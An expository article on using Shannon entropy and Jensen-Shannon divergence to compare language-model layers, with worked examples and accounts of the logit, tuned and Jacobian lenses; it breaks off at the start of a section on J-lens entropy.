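# Using Jensen-Shannon divergence and entropy across layers to compare internal representations in neural language models

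## What entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence measure in a layered model

In information theory, Shannon entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes, and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. Researchers compute both at successive layers of neural language models to find out where in the network a prediction forms and how the processing of one input differs from that of another. Both measures require probability distributions, but a language model produces one only at its end, as its prediction of the next word, so this section starts with how the model produces that distribution.

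### From a token to a forecast

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often several dozen of them. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of that list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The length is the same at every layer. The *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for one token position after that layer.

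A layer changes the hidden state by adding to it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes an update from the hidden states at this position and earlier ones, which is how information moves between tokens. The feed-forward part then computes a second update from the one position alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as an equation, which in slightly simpler notation is

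h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the attention and feed-forward updates. If a hidden state begins (2, −1) and the two updates begin (0.5, 0) and (−1, 3), the next hidden state begins (1.5, 2).

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*. Its value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Layers can be compared because each one takes its input from the same space and writes its output back into it. Addition can still erase earlier content, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this by adding the negative of that content.

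Three operations turn the last hidden state into probabilities. Normalisation first rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding*, a large matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the result and yields one score, or logit, for each token. Finally the *softmax* function turns the scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)), with the sum running over all tokens y

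Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 1.946, 0.693 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit would change nothing. Multiplying them all by the same factor would: doubled logits give 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, the same ranking with far more confidence at the top. The size of the vector that reaches the unembedding therefore matters as well as its direction, and normalisation is the step that controls it. (Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, which is harmless for their purposes but would not be for a calculation of entropy.)

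Some recent models do not simply add each layer's output to a single residual stream. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four parallel residual streams and learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's model card (2026) confirms this design, which is called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a different change, "Attention Residuals", as one of the model's foundations. Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that such a model learns how much each earlier depth's output should contribute to the current vector, whereas an ordinary transformer adds all the outputs together.

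Models with several streams still end in a next-token distribution, so measures on the output work unchanged. Measures on the layers in between require choosing which vector counts as the hidden state. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream, and their experiment suggests that picking one of several at random is a poor solution. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set pairs of streams to zero, and measured how far the output distribution moved. With streams 0 and 1 both removed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage on average across layers, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. The rest of this account assumes a single stream unless stated otherwise.

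### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution p is the average surprise of a draw from it, where an outcome of probability p(x) has surprise −log p(x):

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Outcomes with zero probability contribute nothing to entropy. The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when a single outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of outcomes, when all are equally likely. For a language model, vocabulary size sets this maximum, which is 15.0 bits for 33,000 tokens and 17.2 bits for 152,000.

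For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which sum to 1.157 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.2, so a model with this prediction is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among 2.2 tokens. Doubling the logits, as above, lowers the entropy to 0.512 bits without changing the order of the candidates.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens they belong to. Assigning the same three probabilities to the tokens in any order still gives an entropy of 1.157 bits.

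### KL divergence and its drawbacks

To compare two distributions, the usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

A good code gives short codewords to likely outcomes. If outcomes come from p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per outcome that a code designed for q uses than a code designed for p would. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

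KL divergence is awkward for comparing predictions because it depends on the order of its arguments and has no upper limit. For r = (0.5, 0.5, 0), D(r‖p) is 0.418 bits, while D(p‖r) is infinite because p assigns the third outcome a probability of 0.1 and r assigns it zero. In exact arithmetic a softmax never outputs zero, though rounding can produce one. Even without zeros, very small probabilities can make the divergence so large that a few cases dominate an average. If one model assigns a token a probability of 1 and another assigns it one in a thousand, the KL divergence from the first to the second is 9.97 bits; at one in a million, it is 19.93 bits.

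### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a family of measures that stay defined when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows. The member of the family in common use compares each distribution with their even mixture, m = ½(p + q), and averages the two results:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

The mixture gives positive probability to every outcome that either distribution allows, so neither term can be infinite. Swapping p and q changes nothing. There is also a second way to write the same quantity, as the entropy of the mixture minus the average of the two entropies:

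JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

To see that the two agree, split each logarithm of a ratio in the first form into a difference:

½ Σ p log p + ½ Σ q log q − Σ ½(p + q) log m

The first two sums are −½H(p) and −½H(q). The third is −Σ m log m, or H(m), because ½(p + q) is m. The second form explains the name, because Jensen's inequality implies that a mixture's entropy is never lower than the average entropy of its parts. The second form also makes it possible to compute a JSD from just three entropies.

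The choice of m as the reference may look arbitrary, but Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, give a good reason for it. Suppose a source flips a fair coin before every symbol to decide whether to draw from p or from q, and a listener who cannot see the coin has to settle on one code for everything. For any candidate code, designed for some distribution s, the average waste is

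½ D(p‖s) + ½ D(q‖s) = JSD(p, q) + D(m‖s)

The last term is zero only when s equals m, so the mixture is the best single distribution to use in place of the pair. JSD is the waste that remains even with that choice.

For example, let p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) be a model's forecast over "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa" after one prompt, and q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) its forecast after another. Both have an entropy of 1.157 bits. Their mixture m = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has an entropy of 1.522 bits, so the JSD is 1.522 − 1.157 = 0.365 bits. The first form gives the same answer, since D(p‖m) = 0.7 log₂ 1.75 + 0.1 log₂ 0.25 = 0.365 bits and D(q‖m) is equal to it by symmetry.

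The 0.365 is also the average information, in bits, that one word gives about which distribution it came from. Suppose someone picks p or q by flipping a fair coin, draws one word from it and shows an observer only the word. Before seeing the word, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about which distribution was picked. Seeing "tea" raises the probability of p from 0.5 to 0.875, while "coffee" leaves it at 0.5.

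| Word | p | q | Mixture | Probability that the word came from p | Contribution to JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.1826 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cocoa | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.1826 |

The observer's uncertainty about the coin falls on average from 1 bit to 0.635 bits, and the JSD is this decrease of 0.365 bits. One draw can reveal at most the 1 bit of uncertainty in the coin flip, so JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit (0.693 nats) for distributions with no outcome in common.

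An observer who always names the likelier source would be right 80% of the time here. Lin's paper derives bounds that relate the divergence to the error rate of such guesses. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) uses a related fact about classifiers that output a probability for each source. One bit minus such a classifier's average log loss never exceeds the JSD, and an ideal classifier reaches it. A trained classifier therefore gives a lower bound on the JSD when a researcher has only samples and no formula for either distribution.

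Each token's contribution to JSD is zero or positive, so a difference between two distributions can be traced to particular tokens. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. They compared the next-token distributions after matched conversations with and without the hints. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands, accounted for more than 90% of the JSD. These tokens were the opening pieces of film titles associated with the group in question. They chose JSD over KL divergence because such a token can have a substantial probability in one condition and almost none in the other. The choice mattered little for ranking layers by their effect on the output, since seven to nine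 of the top ten layers stayed the same with a symmetric version of KL divergence or with total variation distance.

Language researchers adopted JSD long before transformers because it can handle missing outcomes. Dagan, Lee and Pereira (2008) believed they were the first to use it in statistical language processing, in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, which first appeared in the late 1990s. They wanted to estimate the probability of word pairs that never occur in a training corpus by using data on similar words, and judged two words similar if similar words tended to follow them. Corpus counts contain many zeros, and KL divergence would have required them to adjust every zero first, while JSD did not. In a test of choosing the right verb for a noun, the JSD-based method made significantly fewer errors than an earlier smoothing technique.

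### What the ceiling costs, and the square root

JSD has an upper limit of 1 bit and loses resolution near it. In the earlier example, where one model is certain of a token to which another gives one chance in a thousand, the JSD is 0.994 bits. If that chance falls to one in a million, JSD rises only to 0.99999 bits, a difference too small to see on a plot, while the KL divergence doubles. JSD can also be close to zero when KL divergence is infinite. If one distribution puts a probability of 0.001 on a word that the other excludes, and they otherwise agree as closely as they can, KL divergence in one direction is infinite and JSD is about 0.0005 bits. Dorent and colleagues derived the exact smallest KL divergence possible for each value of JSD, and showed that it grows without limit as JSD approaches its maximum. A large JSD therefore guarantees a large KL divergence, but a large KL divergence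 can occur with almost any JSD above zero. JSD's low sensitivity to rare tokens is useful for typical predictions, where those tokens are mostly noise, but it may make JSD a poor choice for studying rare tokens themselves.

JSD can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so it is not strictly a distance in the geometrical sense. For example, the JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but the JSD between each of them and (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.311 bits, or 0.623 in total. The JSDs between neighbouring layers therefore do not add up to a path length.

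Taking the square root of JSD restores the triangle inequality. In the example, the two steps become 0.558 each and sum to 1.116, which is longer than the direct route of 1. Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced this metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Briët and colleagues credit them with proving that JSD is the square of a metric. Briët and colleagues then proved the stronger result that distributions can be represented as points in a (possibly infinite-dimensional) space where JSD is the squared straight-line distance between them.

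Software makes it easy to confuse the divergence with its square root. The function `jensenshannon` in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, returns the square root and uses natural logarithms by default. For the tea and cocoa forecasts it gives 0.503. With base 2 it gives 0.604, which must be squared to get the divergence of 0.365 bits. A published value of "0.5" could therefore refer to different amounts of divergence, and readers need to know the base and whether the square root was taken before comparing it with other values.

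### Why one measure cannot replace the other

The tea and cocoa forecasts have the same entropy, although their most likely words differ. Entropy can also change a lot when the forecast barely changes, and real vocabularies are large enough for this to matter. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 1 in one setting, and in another gives it 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 50,000 other tokens. The entropy rises from 0 to 2.03 bits because that 0.1 is spread over so many tokens. The JSD between the two forecasts is only 0.052 bits, because the second would still produce the same token nine times in ten.

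If entropy changes between two layers, the distribution has changed, since identical distributions have identical entropies. But entropy does not show which tokens gained or lost probability, and it can stay flat while the prediction changes. JSD is positive whenever two distributions differ, but it is symmetric, so the same value of 0.052 bits can result from a model growing more certain or less certain. Researchers who want to follow a prediction through the layers therefore have reason to compute both. Both measures require a probability distribution at each layer, and a hidden state is not one, because its values can be negative and need not sum to 1.

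## Choosing what to treat as the distribution

To compute entropy at a middle layer, researchers must first construct a distribution from the hidden states. They mostly do this in one of three ways. They convert the hidden state into a prediction over the vocabulary, collect hidden states from many inputs and describe how those states vary, or measure how evenly the states of one prompt spread over different directions. "The entropy at layer 12" could refer to the result of any of these methods, and one result can rise at the same layer where another falls.

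### Predictions, samples and spectra

A *lens* is a method that turns an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, which a softmax then turns into probabilities. The simplest one, the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding directly to the intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso et al., 2025) uses it to compute one entropy for each token at each layer. The outcomes are vocabulary tokens, and a low entropy means that the model would strongly favour a few of them if it stopped at that layer.

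An *activation sample* consists of the hidden states that many inputs produce at one layer, treated as draws from a distribution. Hidden states are lists of real numbers and almost never repeat exactly, so the researcher has to sort them into a limited number of outcomes. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) does this by scattering points at random over a sphere, measuring the cosine between each hidden state and every point, and applying a softmax to the cosines, which gives each state a partial membership of every point. Averaging the memberships over all texts and positions gives one distribution, and so one entropy, per layer. This entropy describes a layer on a particular dataset, not any single token. If half the states belonged wholly to one point and half to another, each state's membership distribution would have zero entropy, but the layer's distribution would have an entropy of 1 bit.

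A *spectrum* describes how the hidden states of one prompt are spread across different directions. The researcher stacks the states as rows of a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the squares of these values by their total gives a probability distribution. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses the entropy of this distribution, called *matrix-based entropy*, to measure the diversity of a prompt's token states. The entropy is zero when all the states lie on one line.

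The three entropies have different maximums, so equal values do not mean equal spread. For a lens over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, entropy can reach 17.0 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens has at most 100 non-zero singular values, which limits matrix-based entropy to 6.6 bits. A value of 5 bits is therefore less than a third of the maximum for the lens but about three quarters of the maximum for the spectrum. For an activation sample, the maximum depends on how many points or bins the researcher chose.

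JSD also requires both distributions to cover the same outcomes, because it compares probabilities outcome by outcome. Lens distributions from one model meet this requirement because they share a vocabulary. Spectra do not, because a spectrum shows how much of the states lies along each direction but not which directions these are. Two prompts whose states have no direction in common can therefore have identical spectra and a JSD of zero.

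### How the entropies disagree

In this small example, three choices of distribution give three different entropies for one layer. Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of two words, and uses the two numbers in each state directly as logits, without normalisation. After some layer, both tokens of a prompt have the hidden state (1, 1). Each token's lens distribution is even, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the matrix-based entropy is 0 because both states lie on one line. After the next layer, the states are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each token's prediction is now confident, with an entropy of 0.13 bits, while the matrix-based entropy rises to 1 bit because the states fill two directions equally. Suppose also that every prompt in the dataset produces these same states. A sample taken at the second token then contains one repeated state at each layer, so its entropy is 0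 at both layers if each distinct state counts as one outcome.

Studies of Llama models, a family of open models from Meta, report differently shaped entropy curves for different choices of distribution. Ali and colleagues found that lens entropy starts low, stays high over a long plateau and falls at the end. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports nearly the opposite shape for matrix-based entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32. For activation samples, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy rises with depth at any given token position. That study ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B and collected the hidden states at fixed positions.

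These studies used different texts and model sizes, so their curves do not match layer by layer. Size alone probably does not explain the difference in shape, because Ali and colleagues found that lens profiles within a model family line up well at the same fraction of total depth.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured both lens entropy and matrix-based entropy in open models from several families. In roughly the last 15% of layers, matrix-based entropy recovered from its low in the middle of the network, while lens entropy fell faster than before. They computed the spectra mainly on school mathematics problems and the lens entropies on Wikipedia articles, but the spectra behaved very similarly on code, web prose and harder mathematics, so the difference in datasets is unlikely to explain why the two entropies moved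 in opposite directions. The two results are compatible because, as in the small example, each token's state moves towards its own next word, which sharpens individual predictions and moves the states apart.

### Softmax over the coordinates

Softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities, so one can apply it directly to the hidden state, without a lens. The outcomes are then the coordinates of the vector. This is a problem because the choice of coordinates can change without changing what the model does.

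Take the hidden state h = (3, 0). Softmax gives 0.953 and 0.047, with an entropy of 0.28 bits. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), whose softmax is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Now suppose an engineer applies this rotation to everything that the layers write into the residual stream, and builds the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The altered model gives exactly the same output for every input, yet the "entropy of the hidden state" has gone from 0.28 bits to 1 bit. (Normalisation is no obstacle when it divides a vector by its root mean square, because rotation preserves length. The engineer can merge any scaling factors for individual coordinates into the next matrix first.)

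Lens distributions and spectra pass this test. The logits stay the same because the unembedding is one of the matrices that absorb the reverse rotation, and rotation does not change singular values. *Learning is Forgetting* also uses a softmax, but its random points have no preferred direction, so the problem comes from treating coordinates as outcomes rather than from the softmax.

The size and sign of the coordinates also cause problems. Doubling h to (6, 0) cuts the entropy from 0.28 to 0.025 bits, so changes in entropy across layers may mostly reflect changes in vector length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the hidden states of ordinary tokens grow sharply in the later part of the network. A single coordinate can also determine the entropy. In a state of 4,096 numbers with one coordinate at 20 and the rest at 0, the entropy is about 0.0003 bits, but changing that coordinate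 to −20 raises it to 12 bits.

Some published work uses the shortcut to produce inputs for classifiers. To detect false statements in a model's answers, *HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) applies a softmax to hidden states and compares nearby layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The researchers chose this measure over JSD because it still varies smoothly when distributions do not overlap. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) uses the same construction to test whether such detectors transfer between English and Arabic.

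Using these distances alone, Dasgupta and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 81.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. But a classifier trained and tested on one model can exploit regularities that depend on that model's coordinates, so this result doesn't show that the distances measure uncertainty or are comparable between models. Some of the distances were also between attention weights, which really are probabilities. Cosine similarities between layers, which rotation doesn't change, did almost as well by themselves, at 80.9%.

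### Attention weights

Some quantities inside a transformer are already distributions. Each attention layer contains several *heads* that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. A softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and they form one row of the head's attention matrix. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) computes the entropy of each row and averages the results to get one value per head. A high value means the head spreads its weights over many positions.

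Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues averaged row entropies over the heads of each layer and found that the average fell abruptly after the first few layers, from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4. They also warn that low row entropy does not identify what a head is doing. A head has near-zero entropy whether it puts all its weight on the first token of the text, the current token or the previous token.

Attention rows of different lengths are hard to compare because their maximum entropies differ. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row always has zero entropy, while the thousandth row can reach almost 10 bits. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) recorded attention entropy and output entropy as four small models answered questions from TruthfulQA. Llama-3.2-1B had the second-highest output entropy but the lowest attention entropy. However,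 the answers averaged 26 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 431 for a Qwen model, so some of the differences in attention entropy between models may come from row length. Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of its length would remove the difference in maximums.

JSD between two heads compares how they distribute attention from the same token, so the heads need to be paired in a sensible way. *RealFormer* (2020) paired heads with the same number in adjacent layers of BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next word. In a standard transformer, head 3 of one layer has no special relation to head 3 of the next, so the paper treats the divergences in standard BERT as essentially random and uses them only as a reference. The pairing makes sense for the RealFormer model because each head passes its attention scores to the same-numbered head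 in the next layer.

Averaging over heads avoids the need to pair them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this to compare whole models in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*. As a baseline for judging whether a divergence was large, they used the divergence between two versions of Vicuna 13B whose training differed only slightly. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by more than this baseline in all three model families they tested, but training a model to follow instructions did so only for Vicuna 13B. The formula they print as "J-S divergence" averages the KL divergences in both directions and sums over the rows, so unlike the JSD, it has no upper limit, and it grows with sentence length. Their comparisons with the baseline still hold because both sides use the same formula, but the values are not comparable with JSDs from other studies.

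### Importance scores

Any set of non-negative scores can be turned into a distribution by dividing each score by the total. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) did this with word importance in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. They trained BERT to find answers in a passage, then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word's vector contributed to the answer at each of the 12 layers. They normalised the sizes of these contributions and computed the JSD between every pair of layers, averaged over 1,000 examples.

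They did this separately for the two most important words in each layer and for all the remaining words. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the JSD between layers ranged from 0.08 to 0.72 for the top two words and from 0.09 to 0.26 for the rest. They concluded that the top few words reveal a layer's function and that the others should be left out.

Keeping only the top words can create much of this contrast by itself. Suppose one layer gives four words the scores 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, another gives them 0.09, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.10, and the layers agree on the score of every other word, all of which are below 0.08. The JSD over the full passage is 0.003 bits. If we keep only each layer's top two words, the distributions share no words and the JSD rises to 1 bit. A report that gives a JSD between truncated distributions should therefore also give the untruncated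 value.

### Matching the distribution to the question

| Question | Distribution | Unit of analysis | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? | Lens distribution | One token position | The lens may misread the state, especially in early layers |
| How much do hidden states vary over inputs? | Activation sample | A dataset | The value depends on the sample and on how the researcher sorts states into outcomes |
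| How many directions do the states fill? | Spectrum | One prompt | One very large state can dominate, and the spectrum does not identify the directions |
| How widely does a head spread its attention? | Attention row | One token position in one head | Longer rows allow higher entropy, and heads in different layers do not correspond |
| Which words matter to the answer at this layer? | Normalised importance scores | One passage | Keeping only the top words can inflate the JSD |
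| None that is independent of the coordinates | Softmax over coordinates | One token position | A rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged alters the value |

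## Reading a token distribution out of each layer

Researchers use a lens to estimate what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Ordinary training doesn't require middle states to be readable as predictions, so every lens relies on an assumption. The logit lens treats middle states as if they already had the form of final ones. The tuned lens learns a correction from data, and the Jacobian lens computes one from the model's derivatives. The choice of lens changes the entropy and JSD at each layer, sometimes by enough to reverse a conclusion.

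### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state h(ℓ) at the layer and token position of interest.
2. Apply the model's own final normalisation to that state.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding.
4. Apply the softmax.

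In symbols, with W for the unembedding:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

A toy model has two-dimensional hidden states and three vocabulary tokens, whose unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee" and (0, 0) for "cocoa". After some layer the hidden state is (2, 1). Its root mean square is 1.58, and dividing by that gives (1.26, 0.63). The logits are then 1.26, 0.63 and 0, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16, and the entropy is 1.41 bits.

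Skipping the second step produces a misleading curve. Without normalisation, the state (2, 1) gives logits (2, 1, 0) and an entropy of 1.20 bits. If the next layer only doubles the vector to (4, 2), the logits become (4, 2, 0) and the entropy drops to 0.64 bits, although the state's direction and the token ranking stay the same. With normalisation, both layers give 1.41 bits. Real hidden states grow in the later layers, so the entropy in an unnormalised curve can fall only because the states got longer, which looks like growing confidence.

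A simple way to test the code is to compare the lens's distribution at the last layer with the model's output. The lens performs the same operations as the model there, so the two must match, with a JSD of zero up to rounding. A mismatch usually means that the code leaves normalisation out or applies part of it twice. Some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and some can merge the learned scaling of the final normalisation into the unembedding. According to the Tuned Lens library's documentation, users should switch that merging off, because the lens applies the final normalisation itself. Passing the test shows that the code is right, but not that the lens reads the middle layers correctly.

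GPT-2's middle layers gave sensible distributions. In the largest version, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers often decode to nonsense, later ones to words of the right part of speech or register, and still later ones to good guesses. The distributions often came close to the final one long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, a middle layer favoured "oreceptor", while later layers favoured "oregressive".

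According to the post, this works because each layer adds to the running sum, which tends to keep all layers in the same coordinates. A common training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies. A model that rotated its states differently at every layer could make the same predictions, but its layers would be unreadable this way.

The post also gives an example of information the lens misses. A text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked high only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word to copy it, in a form the lens did not show. A word's absence from a lens distribution is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

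### Where the logit lens fails

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to produce plausible predictions for several other open models, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just received. At many layers of BLOOM, the lens gave that token a very high probability. The resulting distribution has low entropy, so a reader who saw only the entropy curve would mistake it for an early, confident prediction.

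Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, which can be present even when individual readings look sensible. They averaged the lens distribution over a large body of text, did the same for the model's output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. If the middle layers held earlier versions of the final prediction, they could be wrong about individual tokens but should not favour the same words across the whole dataset. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

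They give two reasons for the failures. First, the final hidden state is the middle state plus all the later updates, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. If the updates have a non-zero average, the model may rely on that average as a constant, which the lens leaves out. In the tea and coffee model, suppose the later layers always add (−1, 2). The state (2, 1) then becomes (1, 3), so the model predicts "coffee" where the lens shows "tea". Second, the directions along which hidden states vary drift gradually with depth, but often change sharply at the last layer. The unembedding may therefore decode a state incorrectly if it uses an earlier layer's coordinates.

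### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, corrects both problems with one affine map per layer, which is a matrix A(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ):

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The offset b represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The model, including its unembedding, stays fixed. Training starts from A = I and b = 0, which is the logit lens, and adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens distribution. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the actual next token, training does not favour a lens that learns facts about language the model hasn't learned. The original recipe used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

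The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its distributions predicted text better across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Belrose and colleagues compared this lens with one trained directly on Vicuna and found no significant difference on conversations. On general text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output.

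A trained map could still predict well by using patterns in the hidden states that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens when erased. They then erased the same directions inside the model, by fixing the state's component along each one at its average value, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. At every layer of Pythia 160M, changes to the hidden state also shifted the lens distribution and the model's output in more similar directions than when the logit lens was used.

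This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses information that matters to the model, but it does not show that the model has reached the same result from that information by the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) object in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the training objective rewards correlation, and they report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where Kyoto is. A middle state might represent "Japan" before any layer has worked out "Tokyo". If such states usually end in "Tokyo" in the training text, the lens lowers its loss by showing "Tokyo" straight away.

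The objective also determines what the entropy of a tuned lens means. If the map could be any function, its best output for a given state would be the average of the final distributions that follow from that state, for the same reason that the mixture is the best single code for a pair of distributions. For example, a state might lead to a final forecast that puts all its probability on "tea" half the time and on "coffee" the other half, depending on what attention brings in from earlier tokens. The ideal lens would give the two words even odds, with an entropy of 1 bit, although every final forecast has zero entropy. That bit is the JSD between the two final forecasts. High entropy under a tuned lens can therefore mean either that the final forecast will be uncertain or that later layers have yet to add decisive information.

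### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, working at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find what a state makes the model likely to say at some point, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state would change if one nudged each number in a middle state. The J-lens averages these matrices over positions and texts:

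J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and texts

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

In the formula, t′ ranges over the current position and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts resembling the model's training data. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code differs slightly from the formula because it sums over the later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states have unusual statistics.

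Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its depth from 0 to 100. J-lens readings were largely uninterpretable in the first third. From about 38 to 92 they showed coherent concepts, many of which were neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. After that they became predictions of the next token. The top J-lens tokens almost never matched the model's next-token choice through most of the early layers. The match rate rose slowly through the middle layers and jumped in the last few.

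It isn't clear whether the early layers hold nothing of this kind, because the lens itself may fail there, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) support that possibility in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They prove that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear prediction of the final state, averaged over the current and later positions. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states were largest in early layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states are known to be far from Gaussian, and that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. In their account, averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and remain similar across positions and contexts. A document's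 topic could therefore survive the averaging, while a property that changes with every word, such as part of speech, would tend to cancel out.

### Does the entropy of a J-lens distribution mean anything?

The softmax of a J-lens reading is a valid probability distribution, so its entropy and JSD are well defined and have their usual properties, but they do not measure uncertainty about the next token.

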